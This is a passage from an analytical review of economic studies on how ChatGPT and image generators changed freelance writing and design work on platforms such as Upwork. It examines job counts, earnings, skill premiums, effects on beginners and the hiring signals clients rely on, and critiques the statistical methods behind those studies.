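| Sign of a strong writer | Lost more jobs? (2023 draft) | Lost more jobs? (published) | Lost more earnings? (2023 draft) | Lost more earnings? (published) |
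|---|---|---|---|---|
| More past jobs | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Higher past earnings | Borderline | Clear | Unclear | Borderline |
| More expert past jobs | Clear | Clear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Top Rated badge | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Higher success rate | Unclear | Clear | Unclear | Clear |
| Higher hourly rate | Borderline | Clear | Unclear | Clear |

The results are most consistent for the badge. On the paper's scale, jobs and earnings both fell about two and a half times as much for writers with the badge as for writers without it.

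The evidence looks firmer in the published paper than in the draft, partly because the draft's main table split freelancers at the median on each measure, while the published table uses the exact values. With that change, the success rate went from showing no effect to showing one of the largest. The average success rate in the sample is 62 percent with a standard deviation of 46 points, which is possible only if most people are close to either 0 or 100. Many of those at 0 are probably newcomers whom no client has assessed yet. If so, the result shows that established writers lost more than new ones, and it is weak evidence about whether good writers lost more than bad ones.

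The draft also tests writers' average ratings from clients, years on the platform and college education. None made a clear difference, and the published paper omits them. Ratings averaged 4.8 out of 5, so they could hardly distinguish strong writers from weak ones.

A more basic difficulty is that strong freelancers work more often, so they have more jobs to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong writer gets a job in 40 months out of 100 and a weak writer in 10, and that ChatGPT takes away a tenth of each writer's jobs. The strong writer loses four jobs and the weak one loses one. When most months are empty, the inverse hyperbolic sine roughly tracks the number of jobs lost, so the strong writer's loss comes out about four times as large, though both lost the same share. Hui and colleagues don't report how often strong and weak writers worked, so the best writers may have lost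 a larger share of their income to AI, or everyone may have lost the same share. If everyone did, the gap between strong and weak writers shrank in dollars but stayed the same as a ratio.

(They don't write out the equation for this test, either. Some people with excellent records in November 2022 had simply had a good run, and their luck would have ended anyway. The comparison with other occupations removes that effect only if the equation lets strong freelancers in every occupation follow their own path after ChatGPT.)

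The paper's claims are more cautious than the publicity. Hui and Reshef warned that the results on skill were suggestive, not definitive, according to Koziatek (2023) in *Study*, an article from the business school where they work. The published abstract still calls the evidence "suggestive", and *AI and jobs* notes that the effects on high-quality workers are not always statistically significant. But the journal's publisher, INFORMS, announced in *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025) that top freelancers were suffering the greatest setbacks. It quoted Hui as saying that every 1 percent of extra past earnings brought a further 0.5 percent drop in jobs and 1.7 percent drop in income.

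The paper says that writers with 1 percent higher past earnings lost an additional 0.5 percent of their jobs and 1.7 percent of their income, which can't be right. A writer with twice the past earnings of another would then have lost about 30 percent more of their jobs and 70 percent more of their income. The paper's own table measures past earnings on a logarithm-like scale, so the 0.5 and 1.7 apply to a writer who had earned about 2.7 times as much. Even a writer with ten times the past earnings would have lost only about 1.2 percentage points more in jobs and 3.9 points more in income.

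### Why a good record might not help

In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Hui, Reshef and Zhou attributed the fact that strong freelancers fared worse to levelling, meaning that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak writers. Price could also be the reason. Strong freelancers charged more per job and didn't significantly cut their prices after ChatGPT appeared, so a free substitute undercut them the most. Strong writers may also have been doing the kinds of job that ChatGPT does well. Hui and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because they had no direct data on job posts, wages or who was using AI.

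Upwork, which earns fees from the work on its platform, gives a different account. Its *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) places the damage in the cheapest and most transactional jobs, including those in writing and translation. Both accounts can be true, since Upwork is describing types of jobs rather than types of freelancers. A writer can earn a Top Rated badge by writing hundreds of cheap product descriptions, and lose more than other writers when clients stop buying them.

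### Earnings are not hourly rates

Writers' total income from the platform fell, which depends on how much work they get as well as what they charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong writer charges $50 an hour and a weak one $20.

| | Strong writer | Weak writer | Ratio of earnings | Ratio of hourly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 20 hours, $1,000 | 10 hours, $200 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
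| After ChatGPT | 16 hours, $800 | 9 hours, $180 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The return to being a strong writer has fallen only because the demand premium has fallen, while the skill premium hasn't changed. Hui and colleagues could observe only the equivalent of the earnings column. Upwork's records included hours for some hourly jobs and no fixed-price ones, and showed each freelancer's asking rate only as of April 2023. In a footnote to the draft, they concede that their results concern relative earnings, not relative wages.

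The limited evidence on prices suggests that they changed little. Writers who had work in a given month took on 4.7 percent fewer jobs and earned 5.1 percent less, so their average pay per job barely changed, though the earnings estimate is imprecise. *AI and jobs* describes a similar pattern among translators, whose earnings fell after Google Translate spread while prices did not change significantly.

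Clients might still have become less willing to pay for a good record, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* (Hui and co-authors) suggests. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) later found that clients gave more weight to price in the job categories most exposed to AI. Strong writers can also lose income by applying for lower-paid work. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that established freelancers in fields such as software bid for proportionally fewer jobs worth over $1,000 when they faced a surge of new competitors.

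### The image generators of 2022

Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis for two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (released in April 2022) and Midjourney (released that July). They treated designers, image editors and artists as the affected group and left out writers. If writers had lost work because of something specific to the winter of 2022, designers shouldn't have lost any in the spring and summer before it. The comparison is also cleaner, because image generators are of little use to freelancers in unrelated fields such as bookkeeping.

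Designers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1 percent and their earnings by 5.2 percent, almost the same as the writers'. In the draft, the designers' falls were larger, at 3.7 and 9.4 percent. Designers with higher past earnings, more expert past jobs or higher success rates clearly lost more. But designers' losses did not clearly differ by hourly rate or by the Top Rated badge, which marked the most consistent difference among writers.

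The match in size may be less reassuring than it looks. Google searches for the two image generators were rare compared with searches for ChatGPT, and Midjourney wasn't available for the first few months of the "after" period, so it is odd that they had as large an effect. The Poisson model doesn't resolve this, because its estimate for designers' jobs is consistent with anything from a halving to a 75 percent rise. *Who Is AI Replacing?* reports that job posts for image work fell by 17 percent, so designers probably did lose work, though it is hard to say how much.

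### Objections and replies

Five months is a short time to judge a new technology, and ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 for most of it. In a reply published by Brookings, the researchers say the losses were still growing at the end of the period, which suggests they weren't a passing shock. The scale of AI writing since then makes a recovery in freelance writing work look unlikely. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) finds that content writing made up 14.5 percent of a sample of ChatGPT conversations, compared with about 1.3 percent of Upwork job posts, though nobody would have hired a freelancer for most of those texts. Five months of data also can't show whether writers later found better-paid work or whether disappointed clients came back.

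The data come from Upwork alone, so they can't distinguish a writer who left for private clients from one who lost work. Hui and colleagues reply that, according to a 2017 paper by the economist John Horton, few freelancers use several platforms and clients don't readily swap online hiring for offline. That evidence is older than ChatGPT. The objection matters most for the result on skill, because the best writers are the most likely to have clients who will follow them elsewhere. But it would explain that result only if strong writers had started leaving in unusual numbers just after November 2022.

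Another possibility is that the pandemic had inflated demand for online writing more than for other remote work, and that writers lost the most when the boom ended. The paper doesn't discuss this, but its data offer some evidence against it. A fading boom, like the rise in interest rates that Iscenko and Millet blame for the fall in job adverts, should have made writers fall behind other freelancers during 2022, and they didn't. That test uses less than a year of data, though. The paper also compares writers with themselves in the same months a year earlier and finds a 9.5 percent fall in earnings. This rules out an ordinary Christmas lull but not the end of a boom, which would also leave writers worse off than the year before.

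The comparison group may have changed too. Hui and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound because they think ChatGPT probably hurt some of the other occupations a little. But it may have helped others. *AI and jobs* reviews a study in which web developers completed more tasks and earned more after ChatGPT came out. If the comparison group was doing better, part of the writers' relative loss reflects that group's gains rather than a fall in writers' own earnings.

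The April 2023 download didn't include closed accounts, so writers who quit and deleted their profiles are missing from the data. This makes the average loss too small, and it could also distort the result on skill. Suppose ten weak writers were earning the same amount, two quit and closed their accounts, and the other eight lost 5 percent. The group lost 24 percent, but the measured loss would be only 5 percent. A group of strong writers who all stayed and lost 8 percent would then seem to have lost more. There is some reason to think weaker freelancers leave first. *AI and jobs* describes a design-contest site where many lower-tier designers left after an automated logo maker arrived, while higher-tier ones stayed for the complex contests. Hui and colleagues mention the closed accounts in a footnote but don't estimate how many there were.

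## Which writing jobs disappeared from freelance platforms

Hui, Reshef and Zhou's data showed how much work writers got, but not which jobs clients had stopped offering. Job posts show this directly. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (*Management Science*, 2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu tracked posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large international freelance marketplace that they don't name. Zhu gives the total as 1,725,587 posts in an article for Imperial College London. A February 2024 draft of the paper uses 1.39 million, of which 131,247 were for writing.

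Clients on the site label each post with the skills they want. An algorithm grouped labels that often appear together, which put copywriting, ghostwriting, article writing and technical writing in one category. The researchers compared three "automation-prone" categories (writing, software and engineering) with three "manual-intensive" ones (data entry, audio services and video services), which they expected ChatGPT to affect much less.

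In the eight months after ChatGPT came out, writing job posts fell by 30 percent relative to the manual-intensive categories, software posts by 21 percent, and engineering posts by 10 percent. In the draft's averages, weekly posts per country fell by roughly 39 percent for writing and roughly 12 percent for manual-intensive work. If writing posts had fallen only as much as manual-intensive posts, 100 would have become 88. They became 61, which is about 30 percent fewer.

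The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, with three other statistical methods putting it anywhere from 21 to 32 percent. Data entry is also an odd choice for a category unaffected by AI, since its posts fell much more than those for audio and video. Measured against audio and video alone, the fall in writing posts is about 34 percent. With only one writing category compared to three others, it's also hard to tell how far they might have diverged by chance. It is reassuring that when the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, they found no significant fall in automation-prone posts.

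However, as few as a quarter of the posts ended with the client choosing a freelancer. If AI mostly removed posts from clients who would never have hired anyone, writers lost less than 30 percent of their work. This may partly explain why the fall in posts is so much larger than the 11 to 14 percent fall in writers' jobs that Hui and colleagues' figures imply, although the two studies also cover different periods and use different comparison groups.

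### Why the average budget went up

The remaining jobs looked slightly better. Clients' maximum budgets in the automation-prone categories rose by 5.7 percent relative to the manual-intensive ones, or about $13 on an average of $222. Posts also listed 2.2 percent more skills, which Demirci and colleagues use as a rough measure of complexity. On that basis, the published abstract of *Who Is AI Replacing?* describes the remaining jobs as more complex and better paid. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* repeats the figures from an article in *Harvard Business Review*.

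The maximum budget figures are weak evidence that writers' pay rose. They combine writing with software and engineering, and they cover only clients who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release, who account for about 35 percent of the data. A maximum budget is also what a client says they might pay, not what a writer receives.

The average pay for writing jobs can rise when low-paid jobs disappear, even if no writer gets a raise. Suppose clients post 100 writing jobs a month, 60 paying $50 and 40 paying $300. If AI takes 30 of the $50 jobs, the average rises from $150 to about $193.

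| | $50 jobs | $300 jobs | Total pay | Average per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | $15,000 | $150 |
| After AI | 30 | 40 | $13,500 | $193 |

The average job now pays 29 percent more, but only because the 30 cheap pieces are gone. No job pays more than it did before, and writers as a group earn 10 percent less. The better job still pays six times as much as the cheap one, so the skill premium hasn't changed. The whole loss falls on the people who would have written the 30 cheap pieces.

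In the Imperial article, Zhu's hunch is that something like this happened, with AI replacing the simpler, shorter jobs. But the cheap jobs were probably not the only ones to go. Half of the posts in the study had a maximum budget of $168 or less, while the average was $337. If the 21 percent of automation-prone posts that disappeared had all come from the cheaper half, the average would have risen by at least 13 percent, not 5.7. So either some expensive jobs went too, or the clients who kept posting changed their habits less than the ones who left. (This is only a rough check, because the $168 and $337 cover all the categories and the whole two years.)

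### Short jobs first

In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 3 million job posts from a US-based marketplace that asked to remain anonymous into 116 narrow categories. With help from GPT-4o, whose answers they checked by hand, they labelled 12 categories substitutable (ChatGPT could do the work itself), 59 complementary (ChatGPT could help a person do it) and 45 unaffected.

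By September 2023, posts in the substitutable categories had fallen by 25 percent relative to the unaffected ones. Posts for "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent, those for property descriptions and other real estate writing by 52 percent, and those for translation of Western European languages by 23 percent.

Much of the 25 percent is growth that writers missed out on, because the number of substitutable posts fell by only 7 percent in absolute terms. This implies that posts in the unaffected categories grew by about a quarter. A writer looking for work on this platform in 2023 would have seen slightly fewer jobs than before, while other fields grew. On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, even the manual-intensive categories shrank.

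Most of the decline was in jobs that clients expected to take one to three weeks. Short jobs aren't always cheap, but this result fits Zhu's hunch better than the budget figures do.

Clients could ask for a novice freelancer at a low price, an intermediate one, or a veteran at a higher price. In the substitutable categories, posts fell by similar amounts at all three levels, so there is little sign that novice writers lost more than veterans in 2023. Novices did lose work in the complementary categories, even though total demand there held up. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that a company's own junior staff, once they had AI, could do the work the company used to give to novice freelancers.

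### More bidders for each job

Competition for the remaining posts increased because not enough freelancers stopped bidding as posts disappeared. Demirci and colleagues found 8.6 percent more bids per post in the automation-prone categories. The average post on the platform already attracted 26 bids, so a typical bid had less than a 4 percent chance of winning even if the client hired someone.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) covers every post, bid and completed transaction on a leading marketplace from September 2021 to August 2023. In the fields that matched ChatGPT's abilities, both posts and bidders declined, but bidders declined less, so there were more bidders per job.

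The effect was strongest in programming because ChatGPT can write code, which let freelancers with little programming experience bid for those jobs, and because the jobs paid more ($345 on average, against $239 for other jobs). Liu and colleagues found that freelancers moved towards programming, especially those who had been applying for the kinds of job most exposed to ChatGPT. Those who moved tended to have better ratings and higher earnings per bid, and they made money from the move.

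Competition therefore probably rose less in writing than in programming, partly because some of the more capable freelancers had left for other work. Their departure also complicates the finding that strong writers on Upwork lost the most earnings. Hui and colleagues kept only freelancers who worked in a single occupation, so a good writer who had moved into programming by April 2023 could have dropped out of their sample, leaving behind the good writers who hadn't adapted.

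### Counts from 2024 to 2026

The careful studies stop in 2023. Later counts are rougher, and several come from companies that earn fees from freelance work. Entrepreneur reported one by Chiu, a co-founder of the content marketing company BuzzSumo, who compared Upwork posts before and after ChatGPT. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives figures from the company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork posts from 2025. Two optimistic figures come from the marketplaces themselves. Freelancer announced one in *Humans Strike Back*, and TechIntelPro's *Upwork report AI skills and high value freelance work surge in 2025* repeats the other, a claim by Upwork.

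| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu | Writing posts on Upwork | November 2022 to February 2024 | −33% |
| Vollna | Writing posts on Upwork | 2025, apparently against 2024 | −32% |
| Upwork | Content writing | August 2025 | +15% |
| Freelancer | Communications jobs | Second quarter of 2025 | +25% |

The two increases are less impressive than they look. Upwork's growth figures compare new US contracts in the first 25 days of August with those in the first 25 days of July, according to the notes to its hiring report for that month. Contracts could rise between those periods and still fall sharply over the year. Freelancer's increase covers a single quarter, and its "communications" category includes contracts, affidavits and research as well as editing and proofreading.

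If both falls are right, and little changed in the ten months between them, Upwork had fewer than half as many writing posts in 2025 as before ChatGPT. Not all of that drop should be attributed to AI writing. Writing was one of only three categories out of 12 that shrank in Chiu's count, but 11 out of 12 shrank in Vollna's, where IT posts fell by 27 percent, almost as much as writing. Perhaps AI had started to reduce demand in the other fields by then, but something else may also have been driving clients away from Upwork. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports one possible cause, that changes to Google search were sending the company fewer new clients.

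### What Upwork now admits

In 2025, Upwork described AI substitution as "real, but limited and transitional", and Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported much the same from the company's research. But according to Huxiu, Upwork's managers told investors on their call about the first quarter of 2026 that AI was clearly hurting client activity on contracts of $500 or less. The company then cut its revenue forecast for the year from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, and said the forecast assumed faster AI automation and no improvement in the labour market.

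This is more believable than the earlier reassurances, because a company that depends on freelance contracts has little to gain from telling investors that AI is replacing them. But a company that has to lower its forecast might prefer to blame AI rather than its own management. Fiverr, a rival marketplace, had a similar split in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures quoted by Huxiu. It had 21.9 percent fewer active buyers than a year earlier, but 13 percent more clients who completed projects worth over $1,000.

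Neither company's figures are specific to writing, but they fit the invented example better than the 2023 budget figures did. In that example, only the cheap jobs disappear.

The change in the price of good writing is less clear. In July 2026, Upwork announced that AI was raising the premium on work that depends on judgement. Vollna's data cast some doubt on this. In writing, design and marketing, the median maximum hourly rate that clients posted for expert-level work fell by about $5 from 2024 to 2025. These are posted maximums, not what experts earned, and Huxiu doesn't give the matching change for entry-level work. If the entry-level maximum didn't change, the skill premium shrank by about $5 an hour.

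### Bigger budgets for AI-related work

AI also creates freelance jobs that some writers could take instead, but there were very few in the first months. The Decoder reports that Demirci and colleagues found 903 posts asking for ChatGPT skills, 82 percent of them in software and web development.

By 2026 there were many more AI-related projects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that these projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in this conclusion, since OpenAI sells the tools and Upwork takes a share of the contracts. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures, which run to April 2026. Compared with other posts in the same line of work and the same month, AI-related posts had fixed budgets about 52 percent larger but offered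 hourly rates only 1.5 percent higher. Their hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

The bigger budgets mostly pay for more work. If a fixed-price job also took 41 percent longer, a budget 52 percent larger would pay about 8 percent more an hour. This is only a rough estimate, because the hours come from a different set of contracts.

The 1.5 percent figure also weakens Upwork's earlier claim, made in 2025, that freelancers doing AI-related work earned over 40 percent more an hour than other freelancers. Upwork compared all AI-related work, much of which is programming, with everything else on the site, from legal advice to data entry. Like the average in the invented example, the result reflects the mix of jobs as well as what any given job pays. Upwork's figure measures earnings and the 1.5 percent measures posted rates, but that difference is unlikely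 to explain a gap this wide.

When AI sped up one freelancer's hourly work, most of the saving went to his clients, according to a case that Upwork has publicized and Huxiu retells. Marcus Grimm, a marketing automation specialist with more than 20 years' experience, went from about four clients at ten hours a week each to about eight at five hours. He still works 40 hours a week. He charges some of his new clients 20 percent more an hour, so each of those clients pays about 40 percent less a week than an old client did, while his own pay rises by at most a fifth. His case may not be typical, because most freelancers have less bargaining power and marketplaces naturally publicize success stories.

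The most obvious new work for writers is repairing AI text. Listings for AI cleanup work as a whole rose by 87 percent, according to a *Guardian* report covered in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026), though freelancers complain that clients offer very little for it.

### What beginners lose

Vollna's figures for 2024 to 2026, which Huxiu also reports, are much worse for beginners than those from 2023. Clients marked almost 15 percent of Upwork posts as entry-level in 2024 and fewer than 9 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell again, by 29.3 percent (from 106,485 to 75,268), while all posts fell by 19.1 percent. That would take the entry-level share below 8 percent.

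These figures cover every field, not just writing, and clients choose the "entry-level" label themselves. Some clients may have become more selective and started choosing "intermediate" for the same job at the same price. A beginner would struggle to win that job whether the work had changed or only the label.

A beginner who loses a $50 job also loses the chance to earn a review from it. Clients on these sites choose among strangers largely by their reviews, and newcomers get their first few from cheap jobs. To continue the invented example, suppose a newcomer needs five reviewed jobs before anyone will trust them with a $300 one. Sixty cheap jobs a month are enough for 12 newcomers to reach that point, and 30 are enough for six. The other six each lose $250 in fees and their chance of ever getting a $300 job, which would pay more than the five cheap jobs combined.

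Newcomers lose practice too, although that may be easier to replace. In the trials by Lira and colleagues, people who practised with an AI tool wrote better cover letters without it afterwards. Newcomers can learn something about writing that way, but they can't get client reviews or learn how to handle a client who changes the brief halfway through.

AI-related work is unlikely to give beginners another way to start freelancing. Only about 4 percent of Upwork's IT posts involving AI are entry-level, and nearly 47 percent are for experts.

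The pattern is similar in salaried work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, not by paying them less. The same could be true of freelance writing, where the number of posts has fallen sharply but there is little evidence that rates have. A survey of what working writers charge would then miss most of the harm, because it would leave out the people who never got a first job.

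If fewer beginners gain experience, clients will have fewer experienced writers to choose from in five or ten years, and the skill premium could rise. Whether it does will depend on how much clients still want from those writers that AI can't do.

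## What clients weigh when they hire on Upwork, 2021 to 2026

Job posts don't show whom clients hire. Siddiq and Zhang, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used Upwork hiring records to test whether a strong profile still wins as much work as it did before ChatGPT, and whether a low price wins more. Their June 2026 paper follows the same freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026, almost three years beyond Hui and colleagues' data. They were testing for commoditization, in which clients who expect AI to even out quality start choosing by price.

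### The freelancers and their fields

In March 2026 Siddiq and Zhang collected all 201,857 freelancer profiles that Upwork's search would show them. They kept the 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and whose profile listed a field of work. These freelancers won 2.26 million contracts over the 21 quarters, or about two per person per quarter, but 52 percent of the time a freelancer won none in a given quarter.

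Siddiq and Zhang ranked fields by AI exposure, using scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou and colleagues. The scores count a task as exposed if a language model, with no extra software, could at least halve the time it takes. Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to match Upwork's fields to the occupations in that paper.

| Field on Upwork | AI exposure |
|---|---|
| Translation | 0.80 |
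| Creative writing | 0.67 |
| Copywriting, articles and blogs | 0.62 |
| Editing and proofreading | 0.53 |
| Technical writing | 0.33 |
| Mobile and desktop software development | 0.05 |
| Search engine optimization | 0.02 |
| Graphic design, audio production | 0.00 |

Siddiq and Zhang report each effect as the difference between translation, the most exposed field, and a field with an exposure score of zero. They assume effects grow linearly with exposure, so each effect would be about three quarters as large for a copywriter.

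Some of the low scores are hard to believe. Graphic designers and software developers score at or near zero, but the earlier platform studies found that demand for both fell after AI tools arrived. If AI also hurt the comparison group, the estimates are too small. Search engine optimization also scores near zero, although copywriting and content writing are among the ten most common skills that Upwork's sales and marketing freelancers list. The study therefore probably counts some people who write for a living as barely exposed.

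### Predicting who gets work

Siddiq and Zhang sorted what clients see on a profile into four groups:

- Self-presentation: the freelancer's title, description, skill tags and country.
- Credentials: education, past employment and portfolio.
- Reputation: past contracts, client feedback, ratings and badges.
- Price: the hourly rate the freelancer asks for.

They call the first three "human capital signals", because clients use them to judge ability.

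Most of a profile is free text. Siddiq and Zhang used a small language model to turn each passage into 384 numbers, which avoided deciding in advance which words mattered. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. As a check, they paired each freelancer with the person whose self-presentation was most similar. The two worked in the same broad field 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for random pairs.

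For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang then fitted an equation that predicts a freelancer's contracts from all four groups. They predicted each person's contracts with an equation fitted to other people. The equations explained about a third of the variation in who got work. The rest depended on things they couldn't see, such as cover letters, the order of search results and luck.

They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing up a joint result, to measure how much each group contributed to a prediction. Leaving out one group to see how much the prediction changes can be misleading because the groups overlap. A freelancer with excellent reviews usually has an impressive portfolio too, so removing either one may barely change the prediction. The Shapley method adds the groups one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each changes the prediction.

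Suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter, and the prediction uses only two groups of factors, reputation and price. These numbers are invented. Ana's reputation alone would raise the prediction for her to 5, and her price alone would raise it to 3. With both, the prediction is 5.5.

| Order | Added by reputation | Added by price |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation first | 3 | 0.5 |
| Price first | 2.5 | 1 |
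| Average (Shapley value) | 2.75 | 0.75 |

The two values add up to 3.5, which is how far Ana's prediction is above the average. A freelancer with poor reviews would have a negative value for reputation. With four groups there are 24 possible orders, and Siddiq and Zhang had to fit 16 versions of the equation for each quarter.

### What changed after ChatGPT

The table shows how the most exposed field changed relative to fields with no exposure. The last column covers April 2025 to March 2026.

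| | Whole period since ChatGPT | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Value of self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Value of credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Value of reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| All three signals together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Value of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The 7.0 percent and 7.8 percent figures largely reflect the same change. Shapley values always add up to the prediction, so when freelancers in a field win fewer contracts, at least one of the four values has to fall. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and base their argument on how the fall was divided. All three signals lost about equally, while price gained.

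After ChatGPT, the profile of a freelancer in an exposed field, such as translation, predicted about 7.8 percent less work than before, relative to the profile of someone in an unexposed field. *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, the business school's summary of the research in UCLA Anderson Review, describes the signals as 7.8 percent less important in predicting who got hired, but the study measured how much work they predicted.

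That could happen without any client caring less about ability, because a profile also reveals the freelancer's trade and each quarter's equation covers every field at once. If clients hire fewer translators, the word "translator" in a title predicts fewer contracts, and the value of self-presentation falls for good and bad translators alike. Linguistics degrees would likewise lower the value of credentials, and lists of past translation jobs would lower the value of reputation. Price would be largely unaffected, because an hourly rate reveals much less about a person's trade. A fall in demand for translators would therefore produce roughly the even split seen across the three signals.

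The gain for price has a similar alternative explanation. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher rates won more contracts. That lead later shrank across the whole market, which raises the value of price for anyone who charges less than average. Translators and writers probably charge less than programmers. If so, their price values would rise even if their own clients had not become more price-conscious. The price values of exposed and unexposed fields had also started to diverge before ChatGPT, although that earlier divergence was only about a seventh of the later effect.

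Siddiq and Zhang got similar results with two other prediction methods and with a different language model for the text, so the results probably don't depend on one equation. But these checks divide up predictions the same way, so they don't separate trade from skill.

Other evidence suggests that reputation came to matter more. *Signaling in the Age of AI* studies Freelancer.com, where some freelancers got an AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. Cover letters then became a weaker guide to which applicants heard back from clients, and the link between reputation scores and hearing back grew 22 percent stronger. The study covers only PHP programming and internet marketing, so a fall in demand for other trades can't distort its results. But its data end in September 2023, and the reputation score also determines the order in which clients see applicants. Clients may have relied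 more on reputation when cover letters became less useful, then less once AI could do more of the work itself.

### The lead of strong freelancers

A more direct test compares freelancers with strong and weak profiles. Siddiq and Zhang gave each person a strength score, the average value of their three signals before ChatGPT, and split the sample at the median. The stronger half won more contracts, which is a demand premium. They then tested whether this lead shrank more in exposed fields than in unexposed ones, and repeated the test comparing freelancers with high and low hourly rates.

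They also shuffled the exposure scores among the 102 fields 2,000 times, repeating the analysis each time, to see how easily chance could produce such results. The table shows how often the shuffled scores produced an effect at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

| Lead in contracts | Whole period | Matched by shuffled scores | Last four quarters | Matched by shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
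| Strong profiles over weak ones | −6.2% | 35% | −10.3% | 17% |
| High rates over low ones | −3.2% | 41% | −7.9% | 12% |

Three of the four changes are statistically significant in the study's main test, and the fourth, 3.2 percent, could easily be chance. That test treats the 49,610 freelancers as independent. The shuffling test is stricter because exposure differs only between fields, and fields rise and fall for many reasons besides AI. None of the four changes is unusual by itself in that test.

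Siddiq and Zhang reply that the two leads rarely shrank together by this much in the shuffled data. It happened 4.4 percent of the time for the whole period and 0.5 percent for the last four quarters. But two declines are less likely to occur together than either is alone, so these percentages overstate the evidence. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining independent tests, allows for this. By that method, chance would produce results this strong about 15 percent of the time for the whole period and about 3 percent for the last year. The evidence that both leads have shrunk is therefore fairly good for 2025 and 2026 and weak for the earlier years.

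The shift towards cheaper freelancers helps to rule out the explanation that clients began to read a high rate as a sign of quality once text became easy to fake. If they had, price would have predicted more about who got hired, and work should have moved towards expensive freelancers. The correlation between the splits by rate and by profile strength was also only 0.07. This may be because rates on Upwork depend so much on the freelancer's trade and country.

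The study doesn't show that cheaper freelancers won more contracts, although UCLA Anderson Review reports the 7.9 percent as an increase. In the last four quarters, contracts in the most exposed field fell by 9.6 percent overall relative to unexposed fields. If that field had equal numbers of cheap and expensive freelancers, the expensive ones lost about 13 percent and the cheap ones about 6 percent. On the same assumption, freelancers with strong profiles lost about 14 percent and those with weak profiles about 4 or 5 percent. So freelancers with weak profiles and low rates lost less than the others, but they didn't gain from commoditization.

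### How much of the narrowing is real

Siddiq and Zhang took the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, which has the same problem as the formula Hui and colleagues used. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) shows that effects on such a scale can't be read as percentages when the outcome can be zero, and here it is zero more than half the time.

The overall fall in contracts is probably larger than the reported 7 percent. If exposed freelancers were idle in about half of all quarters, and AI removed the same share of each one's contracts, that share would have to be between 14 and 22 percent to produce a 7 percent figure. That range is closer to the falls in writing work that the earlier studies of freelance platforms imply.

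The logarithmic scale is a bigger problem when measuring the lead of strong freelancers. In an invented example, a strong translator wins three contracts every quarter, a weak one wins one a year, and each loses a tenth of their work to AI. The strong translator's average falls by 0.09 on the logarithmic scale and the weak one's by 0.02, so the lead narrows by 0.07. Siddiq and Zhang's 6.2 percent corresponds to a narrowing of 0.064, so equal percentage losses could produce their whole result.

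The lead could also narrow through regression to the mean, because some freelancers with strong records in 2022 had been lucky and their good run would have ended anyway.

Siddiq and Zhang's design gives some protection, because they predict each person's contracts from other people's data. But the reputation group includes a freelancer's own past contracts and feedback, so a lucky spell still raises the strength score. The score has a correlation of 0.71 with the log of the number of contracts people won before ChatGPT. Comparing exposed with unexposed fields removes the problem only if luck fades at the same speed in both. Luck might fade at different speeds if, for example, translators and writers get work in more irregular bursts than accountants do.

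### One profile for five years

Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only once, in March 2026, and used it to explain hiring as far back as 2021. They rebuilt only reputation for every quarter, using earlier contracts and feedback. Education and past jobs rarely change, but people rewrite their titles and descriptions, and some will have done so because they lost work to AI.

The snapshot is a bigger problem for price. A translator who charged $40 an hour in 2022 and cut the rate to $20 to stay in work counts as a cheap freelancer for the whole period. If the lower rate brought in contracts, clients would appear to have moved from expensive freelancers to cheap ones, when they had hired the same person for less.

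Siddiq and Zhang's defence is that rates don't move much. Among hourly contracts, the rates people earned before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.85 with their asking rates in 2026. An individual's hourly pay typically varied by about $8 over the period, while asking rates varied by about $46 between people. This is good evidence that the ranking of cheap and expensive freelancers held up, but $8 is more than a quarter of the rate for a writer on $30 an hour.

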